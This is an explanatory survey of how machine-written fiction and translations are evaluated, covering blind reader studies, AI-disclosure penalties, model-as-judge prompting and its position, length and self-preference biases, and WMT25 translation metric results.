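General readers preferred a prompted model's excerpts to those by professionals, while trained writers preferred the professionals', so a developer's conclusion about which wrote better would depend on which group they asked. The trained writers agreed with one another moderately well about quality (kappa = 0.41), but the general readers hardly agreed at all (0.08). This low agreement doesn't mean the general readers' preference was due to chance. If each reader independently chose the model's excerpt 57% of the time, two readers would agree on only 51% of pairs, but thousands of choices would still be enough to detect the preference.

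Fine-tuning may have helped by removing habits that trained writers dislike. A commercial detector classified 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Among the prompted excerpts, trained writers were less likely to choose those that the detector scored as more likely to be machine-written, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect.

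The study doesn't show that a fine-tuned model is a better author than Atwood, because the human competitors were imitating someone else's style and everyone was told what should happen in the passage. It also used only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, one per author, each paired with three human excerpts. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same reversal among experts, from an 82.7% preference for human writing to a 62% preference for the machine. But like the earlier study, it had 28 trained writers imitating 50 authors, so it probably shares much of the same data and adds little independent support.

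### Blind comparisons in 2026

Other blind tests of general readers have had similar results. In a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, more than 86,000 readers compared human and machine passages, and 54% preferred the machine's. According to the newspaper's description, reproduced in Briefly's *Who's a Better Writer*, the AI picked an existing piece of strong writing and wrote its own version, so the human writer had already done some of the work. The readers also chose to take the quiz, so they may not be typical.

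A team at Villanova University gave 1,682 readers six complete short stories, three by humans and three AI versions based on them, according to the Chinese newspaper 新京报's *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026). CNN Indonesia's *Studi* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI stories as better and more interesting, and dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) adds that they couldn't tell which were which. With only three stories of each kind, a different choice of human stories could have changed the result.

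These results make it likely that many general readers now enjoy short machine-written fiction at least as much as human fiction when they don't know the source. They are weaker evidence about how well machines invent stories, because in each case the machine started from a human text or a detailed outline.

### How a label changes the rating

Telling readers that a machine wrote a story can lower their rating of the same text. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, describes 16 experiments in which over 27,000 participants read pieces written by ChatGPT. Participants who believed AI was involved gave ratings 6.2% lower on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. A story that would otherwise get 5 out of 7 would lose about 0.3 points. Changing the story's perspective or presenting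 the work as a collaboration with a person didn't reliably reduce the penalty.

Small studies can easily miss an effect of this size. In their first experiments, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) found no meaningful penalty for short stories, only for emotional poems in the first person. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two 200-word stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and either named a human writer as the author, named Claude or named no one. The average ratings were 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no name, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the gap between the human and Claude labels is about 4%, close to the penalty in the larger study. Detecting it reliably would take nearly 800 readers per label, and this experiment had about 80.

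The label had a much larger effect on how much work readers thought the story had taken. Their typical estimate was 148 minutes when the story was attributed to a human and 6 minutes when it was attributed to Claude. People who thought a story had taken longer also tended to enjoy it more, although they may have assumed that a story they enjoyed must have taken longer.

A label can also reverse a comparison. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story in 99 styles. For 30 of the styles, 556 people chose whether Queneau's version, in English translation, or GPT-4's matched the style better.

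| What readers saw | Chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% |

GPT-4 had a small lead when stories were unlabelled and lost it when readers knew who had written them. Readers react to labels differently, so averages can hide part of the effect. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) reports that disclosing AI help lowered the average rating of stories and often made ratings more varied. Todasco and Cesare found that people who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, but found no such difference among people who liked AI.

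Some readers will guess the source even when researchers hide it, and a wrong guess can affect their judgement as a swapped label would, so it is worth asking them afterwards who they thought wrote the story. A publisher who has to disclose the use of AI should test the story with the AI label showing instead of hiding the source.

### What readers of short pieces miss

Most of these studies used very short texts. A 100,000-word novel is more than 200 times as long as the excerpts by trained writers and fine-tuned models. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon say they limited the length because a short excerpt shows the voice and quality that a writer must keep up in a longer work, and because the models of the time couldn't manage plot and coherence over thousands of words without human help.

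Scholars of narrative distinguish the events of a story from the way the text tells them. A 450-word excerpt mostly shows the telling. A reader can judge its sentences and voice, but not whether the murderer's motive makes sense or whether a character has changed by the end. If the heroine is an only child in chapter 2 and has a brother in chapter 20, someone who reads only one of those chapters won't notice the contradiction. A reader may also enjoy a striking metaphor in an excerpt but find it annoying in the full book if it recurs in every chapter.

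Several of the Torrance questions, such as those about pacing and the ending, make sense only for a complete story. The 2023 models did badly on the ending in particular, with pass rates between 8% and 33%. The later success of excerpts from fine-tuned models doesn't show that models have overcome this weakness, because readers weren't shown an ending.

Like the averaged scores discussed earlier, ratings of single stories don't reveal a lack of variety across stories, even when readers see the complete text. *StoryScope* (2026) uses a program of the same name to describe stories by 304 narrative features. It reports that stories by five AI models clustered together, apart from human ones, and that a classifier could still separate the two groups very accurately after editing had removed differences in style. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes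 a 2025 study in which plot elements recurred across a model's stories, while human plots rarely recurred.

Little is known about how to get reliable ratings of whole novels, and reading time is one obvious obstacle. At 250 words a minute, reading 100,000 words takes nearly seven hours. Comparing two systems on 50 novels each, with three readers per novel, would take about 2,000 hours of reading alone. Ratings may also get worse as texts get longer. Clark and colleagues warn that fluency is the easiest quality to judge when people have a lot to read, and Karpinska and colleagues cite research in which even professional translators struggled to evaluate longer machine translations.

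In one reasonable design, readers would read the whole book, note contradictions and points where they lost interest after each chapter, and judge the plot, characters and ending only after finishing. A second group could rate random excerpts from the same books. If the excerpt ratings predicted the whole-book ratings well, later studies could use excerpts alone, which take less time to rate.

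## How a model judge works and where it is biased

Human evaluation is slow, especially for long texts, so researchers often use a model judge instead. The judge generates its verdict one token at a time, like any other text, so anything in the prompt can influence the verdict, including details unrelated to quality.

### From prompt to score

A typical prompt begins with an instruction and a rubric that describes what each score means. The text or pair of texts to judge comes next, sometimes with a source or a reference answer. The model may have to give its reasoning before the verdict, and it must give the verdict in a set format so that a simple program can extract the score.

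In *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) had models rate how natural chatbot answers sounded in ten languages. The table shows the main parts of their prompt verbatim.

| Part of the prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Score the response generated by a system to a user's request" |
| Meaning of 7 | "fluent {language} text that might have been written by a native human speaker" |
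| Meaning of 5 | "some disfluencies that are noticeable but don't significantly hinder understanding" |
| Meaning of 3 | "highly disfluent. There are several grammatical errors." |
| Meaning of 1 | "incomprehensible or is not in {language}" |
| Format | "Return only the score and nothing else." |

A program inserts the name of the language, the user's request and the answer into the prompt. The prompt ends with "Score (1-7):", so the next token should be the score.

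A model judge can score one text at a time (single scoring) or compare two and answer A, B or tie (pairwise choice). The default pairwise prompt in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) asks for a short explanation and then a verdict in double square brackets. Weak models often ignored this format. Depending on the prompt, the program could not read 22.5% to 78.8% of the verdicts from Vicuna-13B, a small open model.

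Reasoning and references help most when a question has a right answer. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases, even though it could solve some of these problems itself. When the prompt told GPT-4 to solve the problem before judging, it still made 6 mistakes, and in one example it copied an arithmetic error from the answer it was checking. It made 3 mistakes when the researchers first had it solve the problem without seeing the answers, then gave it that solution as a reference. A translation judge can use a human reference in the same way, but a story has no right answer to compare with.

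### Using the probabilities behind a score

A judge that can only answer with a whole number gives many texts the same score. On a scale from 1 to 5, it may give nearly everything a 3. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, get more information from the same judge by using the probability of each possible score. If the scores are $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ and the judge gives them probabilities $p(s_1), \ldots, p(s_n)$, the result is

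$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

Suppose a judge rates the coherence of two stories.

| Story | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most probable score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.35 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 3 | 2.80 |

An ordinary prompt would give both stories a 3, but A has the higher weighted score. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers sampled 20 scores for each text and averaged them. For story A, an average of 20 samples would typically differ from the weighted score by about 0.15.

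G-Eval also has the judge write its own evaluation steps from the criterion, such as reading the article and comparing the summary with it, and adds them to the prompt. On news summaries, G-Eval with GPT-4 had an average item-level Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, compared with 0.474 for the best earlier metric. The correlation was 0.502 without the weighting and 0.500 without the steps. With GPT-3.5 it fell to 0.401, so the choice of model mattered much more than either technique. GPTScore, which uses the text's probability under a language model instead of asking for a rating, had a slightly higher correlation than the GPT-3.5 version, at 0.417.

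### How often GPT-4 agreed with people

Zheng's study did much to popularize model judges. Six chatbots answered 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as ties. They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a random question. The results below are for the first part of each question.

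| Votes counted | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. But the well-known figure of over 80% agreement excludes ties. This removes 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, including every pair on which GPT-4 gave contradictory verdicts.

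A judge can also agree with people more often than two people agree with each other. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. In this study, the majority vote agreed with individual people 90% of the time excluding ties and 81% including them. GPT-4's agreement was close to the first figure but well below the second.

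The result may not apply to stories or translations. GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% for chatbots of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so the average depends on which chatbots are in the test. Choosing between two good stories is like comparing similar chatbots, where agreement was lowest. Only ten of the questions were writing tasks. In a separate test on writing, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped only 42% of the time, compared with 86% for mathematics. The raters also judged general helpfulness, which is weak evidence of whether a translation matches its source or whether readers would enjoy a long plot.

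### Position bias

A judge has position bias if it tends to choose a text because of where the text appears in the prompt. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues generated two answers to each of the 80 questions with GPT-3.5 and had judges compare them in both orders. GPT-4 was consistent for 65% of the questions, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. In most of the inconsistent cases, the judge favoured whichever answer came first. The prompt told the judge to ignore the order, but this seems to have made little difference, since GPT-4 was consistent for only two fewer questions with a shorter prompt that left out the instruction.

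The bias is strongest when the texts are close in quality. When the judge compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model, 98.8% of the verdicts were consistent.

Newer judges still have this bias, but its size and direction vary. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each had to pick a winner in 1,200 pairs of summaries. Swapping the order reversed the result for 24% of pairs with GPT-OSS-120b and 53% with DeepSeek-V3.1. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favours the second position, unlike the judges of 2023. Among 908 pairs of summaries where its verdict depended on the order, it chose whichever summary came second both times for 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times for one.

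*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured position bias in 21 judges as the gap between 50% and the win rate of texts shown in one position. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, and it was generally smaller for frontier and reasoning models. But this measure can miss a lot of inconsistency. Suppose a judge sees each pair in both orders, and picks whichever text is first for 20% of pairs and whichever is second for another 20%. The gap is zero, but the order decides 40% of the judge's verdicts.

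The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the two verdicts agree. This cancels the advantage of position but doubles the number of judgements, and it can't produce a winner when the verdict depends on the order. With DeepSeek-V3.1, more than half of the comparisons would become ties. These ties should be reported separately from pairs rated equal in both orders, since a reversal is not evidence that the texts are equally good. Randomizing the order, as in human evaluations, requires only one judgement per pair, but individual verdicts remain unreliable.

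Greater consistency doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate. Adding three example judgements to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people hardly changed.

### Length bias

Judges may also prefer longer texts. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the items without adding any information, and inserted the reworded items before the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each chose the longer version for 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 chose it for two.

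A common remedy is to estimate what the judge would have chosen if the texts had been equally long. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) does this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. Leaving out the instruction, the idea is

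$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bd)}}$$

where $a$ is the model's advantage, $d$ is how much longer its answer is, and $b$ is the effect of length on the judge. If $a$ is 0.2 and the extra length adds 0.6, the model wins 69% of the time. Setting $d$ to zero reduces this to 55%, which is its length-controlled win rate. The adjustment raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

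Developers can still affect the adjusted score by changing answer length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% just by telling the model how long its answers should be.

The adjustment also treats any advantage that comes with length as bias. That is reasonable for a padded list, but a longer story may be better because it has room to develop its characters. The judge's choices alone may not show whether it prefers a story for its length or its quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examines when such corrections are justified. Across fifteen judges, it found a strong length bias in cheap models and none in frontier ones, so it recommends testing each judge. Comparing stories of similar length avoids much of the problem.

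Even frontier judges can give higher scores to fuller descriptions. In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 score short research ideas and longer write-ups of the same ideas. For ideas from one system, the average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while the importance score fell slightly. The longer version may contain a sounder argument, so the higher score isn't necessarily a bias, but a researcher who compared short ideas with long ones could mistake extra detail for a better idea.

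### Self-preference

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 didn't favour its own answers, and the researchers had too little data to tell whether model judges really have this bias.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models prefer their own writing, using summaries of 2,000 news articles. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each compared their own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. The researchers had no human ratings but could still detect bias by comparing the judges. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 60% of the time, and GPT-3.5 also prefers its own to GPT-4's 60% of the time, at least one of them must be biased. The two rates added up to more than 100% for every pair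 of models.

The researchers then tested whether a model favours its own text because it can recognize it. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries more accurately, and the better a version became at this, the more it preferred them. They also swapped the labels naming the model that wrote each summary. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary labelled with their own name. The swap had no clear effect on the other set or on Llama 2, so the evidence suggests but does not prove that recognition causes the preference.

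*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compares model judges' choices with human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred another model's. The difference, 0.52, is the paper's measure of self-preference. Of the eight models tested, GPT-4 had the highest value, and three had negative values.

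This measure can be high even for an unbiased judge if one model is much better than its rivals. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 95% of pairs, and people pick the worse answer 10% of the time. They will then prefer the other answer in 14% of pairs, mostly by mistake. A perfect judge would agree with them in only 32% of those pairs, but in 99% of the pairs where they prefer GPT-4's answer. Its self-preference score would be 0.67. In the real data, people preferred GPT-4's answer 88% of the time, so this effect could explain much of the measured bias.

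### How predictability returns through the judge

Wataoka and colleagues also suggest that judges may prefer any text they find predictable. A model's own text usually has low perplexity under that model, so a judge could favor its own text without recognizing it. To test this, they sorted pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity under the judge, then compared how often the judge and people chose each answer.

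Five of six open models clearly tended to choose the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people. For four of the models, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers, so predictability seemed to matter more than authorship. The researchers couldn't compute perplexity under GPT-4, so they couldn't test this explanation on the model with the highest self-preference score. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models showed the same tendency to choose lower-perplexity answers.

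If this holds for a judge, predictability still has some influence on the evaluation when that judge replaces perplexity. The judge may score a familiar phrase higher than an original one, even if its rubric rewards originality. The earlier simile about a sock sliding across a drawer could lose points because it is hard to predict, which is also why a scorer gives it high perplexity. People also tend to prefer fairly predictable text, so only the part of the judge's preference that exceeds theirs is bias.

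Some self-preference is justified, because a strong model may have written the better answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates justified from harmful self-preference by checking which answer is objectively better. It found that much of the self-preference of capable models was justified. But when stronger models gave a wrong answer, they favoured it more than weaker models favoured their own wrong answers. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this harmful self-preference.

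Self-preference also varies widely between models. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. The differences ranged from −38% to +90% on one benchmark, so some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that self-preference also depends on the style of the answers and the data used in the later stages of the judge's training.

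The simplest precaution is to use a judge unrelated to any of the systems under test. This may not be enough when machine text is compared with human writing, because the judge may favour machine text in general. G-Eval with GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores than human-written ones, even when people had preferred the human summary.

### Scores near the top of the scale

In the WMT25 study, human raters gave the best system's summaries an average of about 6 out of 7. On each criterion, GPT 4.1, as a judge, gave a 7 to almost every summary from four to nine of the systems. It could still rank the systems well, because weaker systems received fewer 7s. But it couldn't identify the better of two summaries that both got a 7.

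Weighting each possible score by its probability can help separate texts that would otherwise get the same score. If the judge assigns a 7 a probability of 0.95 for one text and 0.80 for another, and the remaining probability goes to a 6, the weighted scores are 6.95 and 6.80. Asking the judge to choose between two texts also forces a distinction, and a stricter description of the top score may spread the scores out.

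Some judges also give higher scores than others. For the same set of research ideas in *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra gave an average of 4.18 out of 5 for importance and Claude Opus 5.5 gave 3.26. Changing only the judge can therefore shift a system's score by almost a point, so researchers need to name the exact judge model and use it for every system they compare.

### Sensitivity to the prompt

A change to the prompt can make one judge more consistent and another less so. When Zheng and colleagues asked for two scores instead of a choice, GPT-3.5's consistency after the answers swapped places rose from 46% to 55%, while GPT-4's fell from 65% to 51%. Renaming the two assistants more than doubled the consistency of Claude-v1, which had tended to favour the name "Assistant A".

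The order in which a rubric lists its scores can also matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats single scoring as a multiple-choice question, in which a judge may favour a score because of its place in the list. It tests six open models on several datasets, including the rated stories of HANNA. It rotates the rubric so that each score appears equally often in each place, to balance out any such effect.

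Researchers who try many prompts and keep the one that favours their own system will get a misleading result, just as they would by changing the rules for excluding human raters. They can avoid this by choosing the prompt on separate texts, publishing it in full, and checking whether the ranking stays the same under a few reasonable rewordings.

### Panels of judges

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposes combining the verdicts of several different models. In one test, the researchers had judges score chatbots' answers to 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, then checked how closely the results correlated with users' original votes on the site. Wataoka and colleagues also suggest using panels to counter self-preference, giving a judge less weight when a text is very predictable to it.

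A panel works best if its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is still right 70% of the time. In Zheng's Chatbot Arena data, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with Claude 95% of the time but with people 87% of the time. Some of that gap comes from careless or unusual human votes, but the models may also share preferences that a panel wouldn't remove.

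Panels can also introduce a bias against models that have no judge on the panel. Suppose each of three judges adds 10 points to the scores of its own model. Averaging reduces the bonus to 3.3 points, but all three models receive it and a fourth model does not.

### Stronger judges and other languages

Model judges have become much better at questions that have a right answer. A GPT-4o judge was correct on only 57% of the difficult pairs in *JudgeBench* (2024), where guessing would give 50%. Two years later, *Reliability without Validity* reported kappas from 0.271 to 0.875 for its 21 judges on the same benchmark. The highest kappa, 0.875, corresponds to about 94% accuracy for a balanced choice between two answers.

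On Zheng's questions, where the standard is human preference, the same judges had kappas between 0.376 and 0.511, so the best judge was only a little better than the worst. The gap is small partly because people disagree about which answer they prefer, and no judge can agree with all of them. Judging stories is more like this task than like checking a calculation.

In *InsightPro*, stronger judges agreed more with people. Three experts scored 72 research ideas on six criteria, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another. The average correlation with the experts was 0.43 for the weakest of five judges, Qwen3.8-27B, and 0.59 for the strongest, GPT-6 Astra. With so few ideas, 0.57 and 0.59 are effectively the same. GPT-6 Astra had also generated all the ideas, so the test can't show whether it would judge its own work fairly against another model's. Readers of fiction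 may also agree with a model at a different rate than experts who assess research do.

Kocmi and colleagues tested judges on open-ended answers in ten languages and on summaries of reviews written in several languages. The judges received the same instructions as the human raters. For each pair of systems, the researchers checked whether the judge ranked them in the same order as people. They did the same for pairs of individual texts written for the same prompt, where the judge also had to match people's ties.

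| Judge | Answers, system level | Answers, item level | Summaries, system level | Summaries, item level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 95% | 57% | 91% | 51% |
| Command A | 93% | 57% | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen3 235B | 91% | 57% | 89% | 49% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 54% | 87% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 44% | 72% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 45% | 71% | 37% |

The large models ranked systems in almost the same order as people did, but agreed with them on only about half of the individual comparisons. Noise in the human ratings explains some of this disagreement. The researchers also suspect that, for summaries, the judges may have ranked the systems correctly by responding to some property of the text other than the criterion in the rubric. For example, a judge that preferred the typical style of large models would put most systems in the right order without checking whether a summary was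 faithful to the reviews.

The percentages are averages over languages, so a judge with a high percentage could still do badly in one of them. A team that wants to use a judge for Icelandic or Hindi should test it against human ratings in that language.

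## How well model judges rate translations

WMT collects human ratings of translations every year, and researchers use them to build and test automatic judges. These judges include the prompted models described in the previous section and learned metrics, which are models trained on human ratings.

### Learned metrics and prompted models

COMET-22 is a widely used learned metric. It uses a language model to turn the source, the translation and a reference into lists of numbers, from which it computes a score. Its developers trained it to predict human ratings, mainly from 2017 to 2019. COMETKiwi works without a reference, and xCOMET marks errors in the translation as well as scoring it. Google's MetricX-25 is built on a larger language model and was trained on ratings from 2015 to 2023.

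Learned metrics are cheap to run, but Almaghout, Federmann and Gao note in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) that these metrics often work less well on languages and kinds of text missing from their training data. The same score may also reflect different translation quality in different languages. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on translations of controlled quality and found this bias. As a result, a system's average score across several languages can disagree with human judgement.

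Kocmi and Federmann introduced the best-known prompted method, GEMBA, in 2023. The original version asked GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to score a translation. On WMT 2022 data, its rankings of whole systems agreed with professional MQM annotations better than those of any earlier metric. Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026), in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, call its results for single segments promising. A second version, GEMBA-MQM, also from 2023, gives the model a few worked examples and asks it to mark errors as a human MQM annotator would.

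A model judge needs no training on ratings, but it can be too strict. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o marked an average of 3.3 errors per segment, while human annotators marked 1.6. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to rate the severity of errors from 1 to 5 and ignored those rated 1 or 2, which brought its scores closer to human scores. They also used GPT-4o's annotations to train a version of COMET. For Chinese to English, this version's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.51 with human scores, compared with 0.47 for a version trained on human annotations. For English to German, the version trained on human annotations had the higher correlation, 0.50 compared with 0.45.

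### Measuring agreement on systems and segments

If two systems are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one is a small mistake. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) takes this into account. For each pair of systems, researchers compute one p-value from people's scores and another from the judge's. Here, a value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, a value near 1 means that the second is, and 0.5 means that the scores don't favour either. For $N$ systems,

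$$\mathrm{SPA} = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\left|p^{\text{people}}_{ij}-p^{\text{judge}}_{ij}\right|\right)$$

Suppose there are three systems.

| Pair | People's p-value | Judge's p-value | Credit | Same winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | Yes |
| A and C | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.72 | Yes |
| B and C | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.85 | No |

The judge picks the same winner as people in two of three pairs, or 67%, but its SPA is 0.84. Its mistake on B and C lowers its SPA only slightly because people could hardly tell which was better. Guessing would give an SPA of about 0.5.

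WMT's 2025 evaluation assessed metrics at the segment level using pairwise accuracy with tie calibration, which compares only translations of the same source segment. Suppose people give three translations 90, 90 and 60, and a metric gives them 0.86, 0.84 and 0.70. The metric orders two pairs correctly but gives different scores to the tied pair. Tie calibration counts score differences below a threshold as ties, using the threshold that gives the metric its highest accuracy. A threshold of 0.03 would make all three pairs correct here, though it might create false ties elsewhere. *TQLite* (2026) uses the same measure and avoids correlation coefficients because small samples and outliers can distort them.

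### What WMT found in 2025

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 automatic judges with human ratings. The table shows average results for some of these judges on the 14 language pairs with reference translations.

| Judge | How it works | System level (SPA) | Segment level (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
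| TASER-Ref | OpenAI's o3, prompted, with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | GPT-4.1 mini, prompted, no reference | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity of meaning to the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Character sequences shared with the reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| MetricX-25 | Learned | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Learned, with reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
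| Sentinel-cand | Learned, given only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Learned, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-src | Learned, given only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Model judges were best at ranking translation systems, but simple comparisons with a reference were best at ranking translations of the same segment. GPT-4.1 did no better on segments than Sentinel-cand, which can't check a translation's accuracy because it isn't given the source. TASER-Ref did well at both levels, so not every prompted model is weak on segments.

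Lavie and colleagues were surprised by the segment results. They suggest that harder and longer texts, fewer segments and a wider range of languages may have contributed. Tied scores may be another cause. Sentinel-src gives every translation of a segment the same score, so it is right about a pair only when people also scored the two translations equally. Its accuracy of 0.193 suggests that people tied on about a fifth of the pairs. Guessing an order at random for every pair would then give an accuracy of about 0.40, which is higher than Claude 4's 0.352. Claude 4 probably gave many translations exactly the same score, and tie calibration couldn't have separated them because it only adds ties.

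One entry, UvA-MT, scored translations by their average token likelihood under a translation model, which amounts to using perplexity. Its developers had first trained the model to make likelihood a better guide to quality. The entry's SPA was still only 0.466, so perplexity ranked the systems no better than guessing would.

The quality of the human reference translations also mattered. They ranked low for English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German. For these pairs, the average SPA of YiSi-1 and chrF was 0.15 to 0.16 lower than for the pairs with the best human translations, while GPT-4.1's was only 0.03 lower.

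Even a statistically significant lead in a judge's scores may not match people's opinion. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a lead of 1.5 points had an 80% chance of being significant by its own scores, but the lead had to reach 6.1 points for an 80% chance that people would find a significant difference too.

Automatic judges were much worse than people at marking the errors themselves. Researchers measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of marked text that is really wrong) with recall $R$ (the share of wrong text that gets marked):

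$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A second human annotator had an average F1 of 47% against the first annotator's marks. The best automatic entry and the larger version of xCOMET each had 13%.

### Systems that optimize the score

Some translation systems write several candidates and keep the one with the highest metric score. Others use a metric as the similarity measure in minimum Bayes risk decoding. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) ranked entries by automatic metrics before the human ratings were ready, and the WMT25 organizers warned that this might favour such systems.

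Suppose a system writes ten candidates for each sentence and outputs the one the metric scores highest. The candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the metric adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 4, so its scores have a standard deviation of 5. The highest of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 7.7 points. Only 9/25 of this gain, or 2.8 points, is a real improvement. The other 4.9 points come from choosing candidates that the metric overrates. Testing more sentences doesn't remove this advantage. A different metric trained on similar ratings probably makes some of the same errors, so it may overrate the system too.

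Lavie and colleagues checked how much tuning to a metric affected their results by leaving out systems that might have been tuned this way. COMET-22's SPA rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25's from 0.711 to 0.756, while GPT-4.1's fell slightly, from 0.849 to 0.840. This closed about half of the gap between COMET-22 and GPT-4.1. They advise against evaluating a system with any metric that was used in its training.

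Developers now optimize for model judges as well. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to choose the better of two candidate translations. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) describe how the company Cohere used model judges to select training translations and reward its translation model during reinforcement learning. The rewards improved accuracy but made translations worse in a few languages with little training data. The researchers attribute the decline to the judge's weakness in those languages.

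Cohere then evaluated the finished model mainly with another model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the WMT 2026 test, this judge gave the model 83.6 and DeepL, a commercial translation service, 81.4. On an older test scored by xCOMET, DeepL led by 81.8 to 80.6. The tests differ in difficulty as well as in judge, so the reversal doesn't prove bias, but it is a reason to have people compare the two systems' translations.

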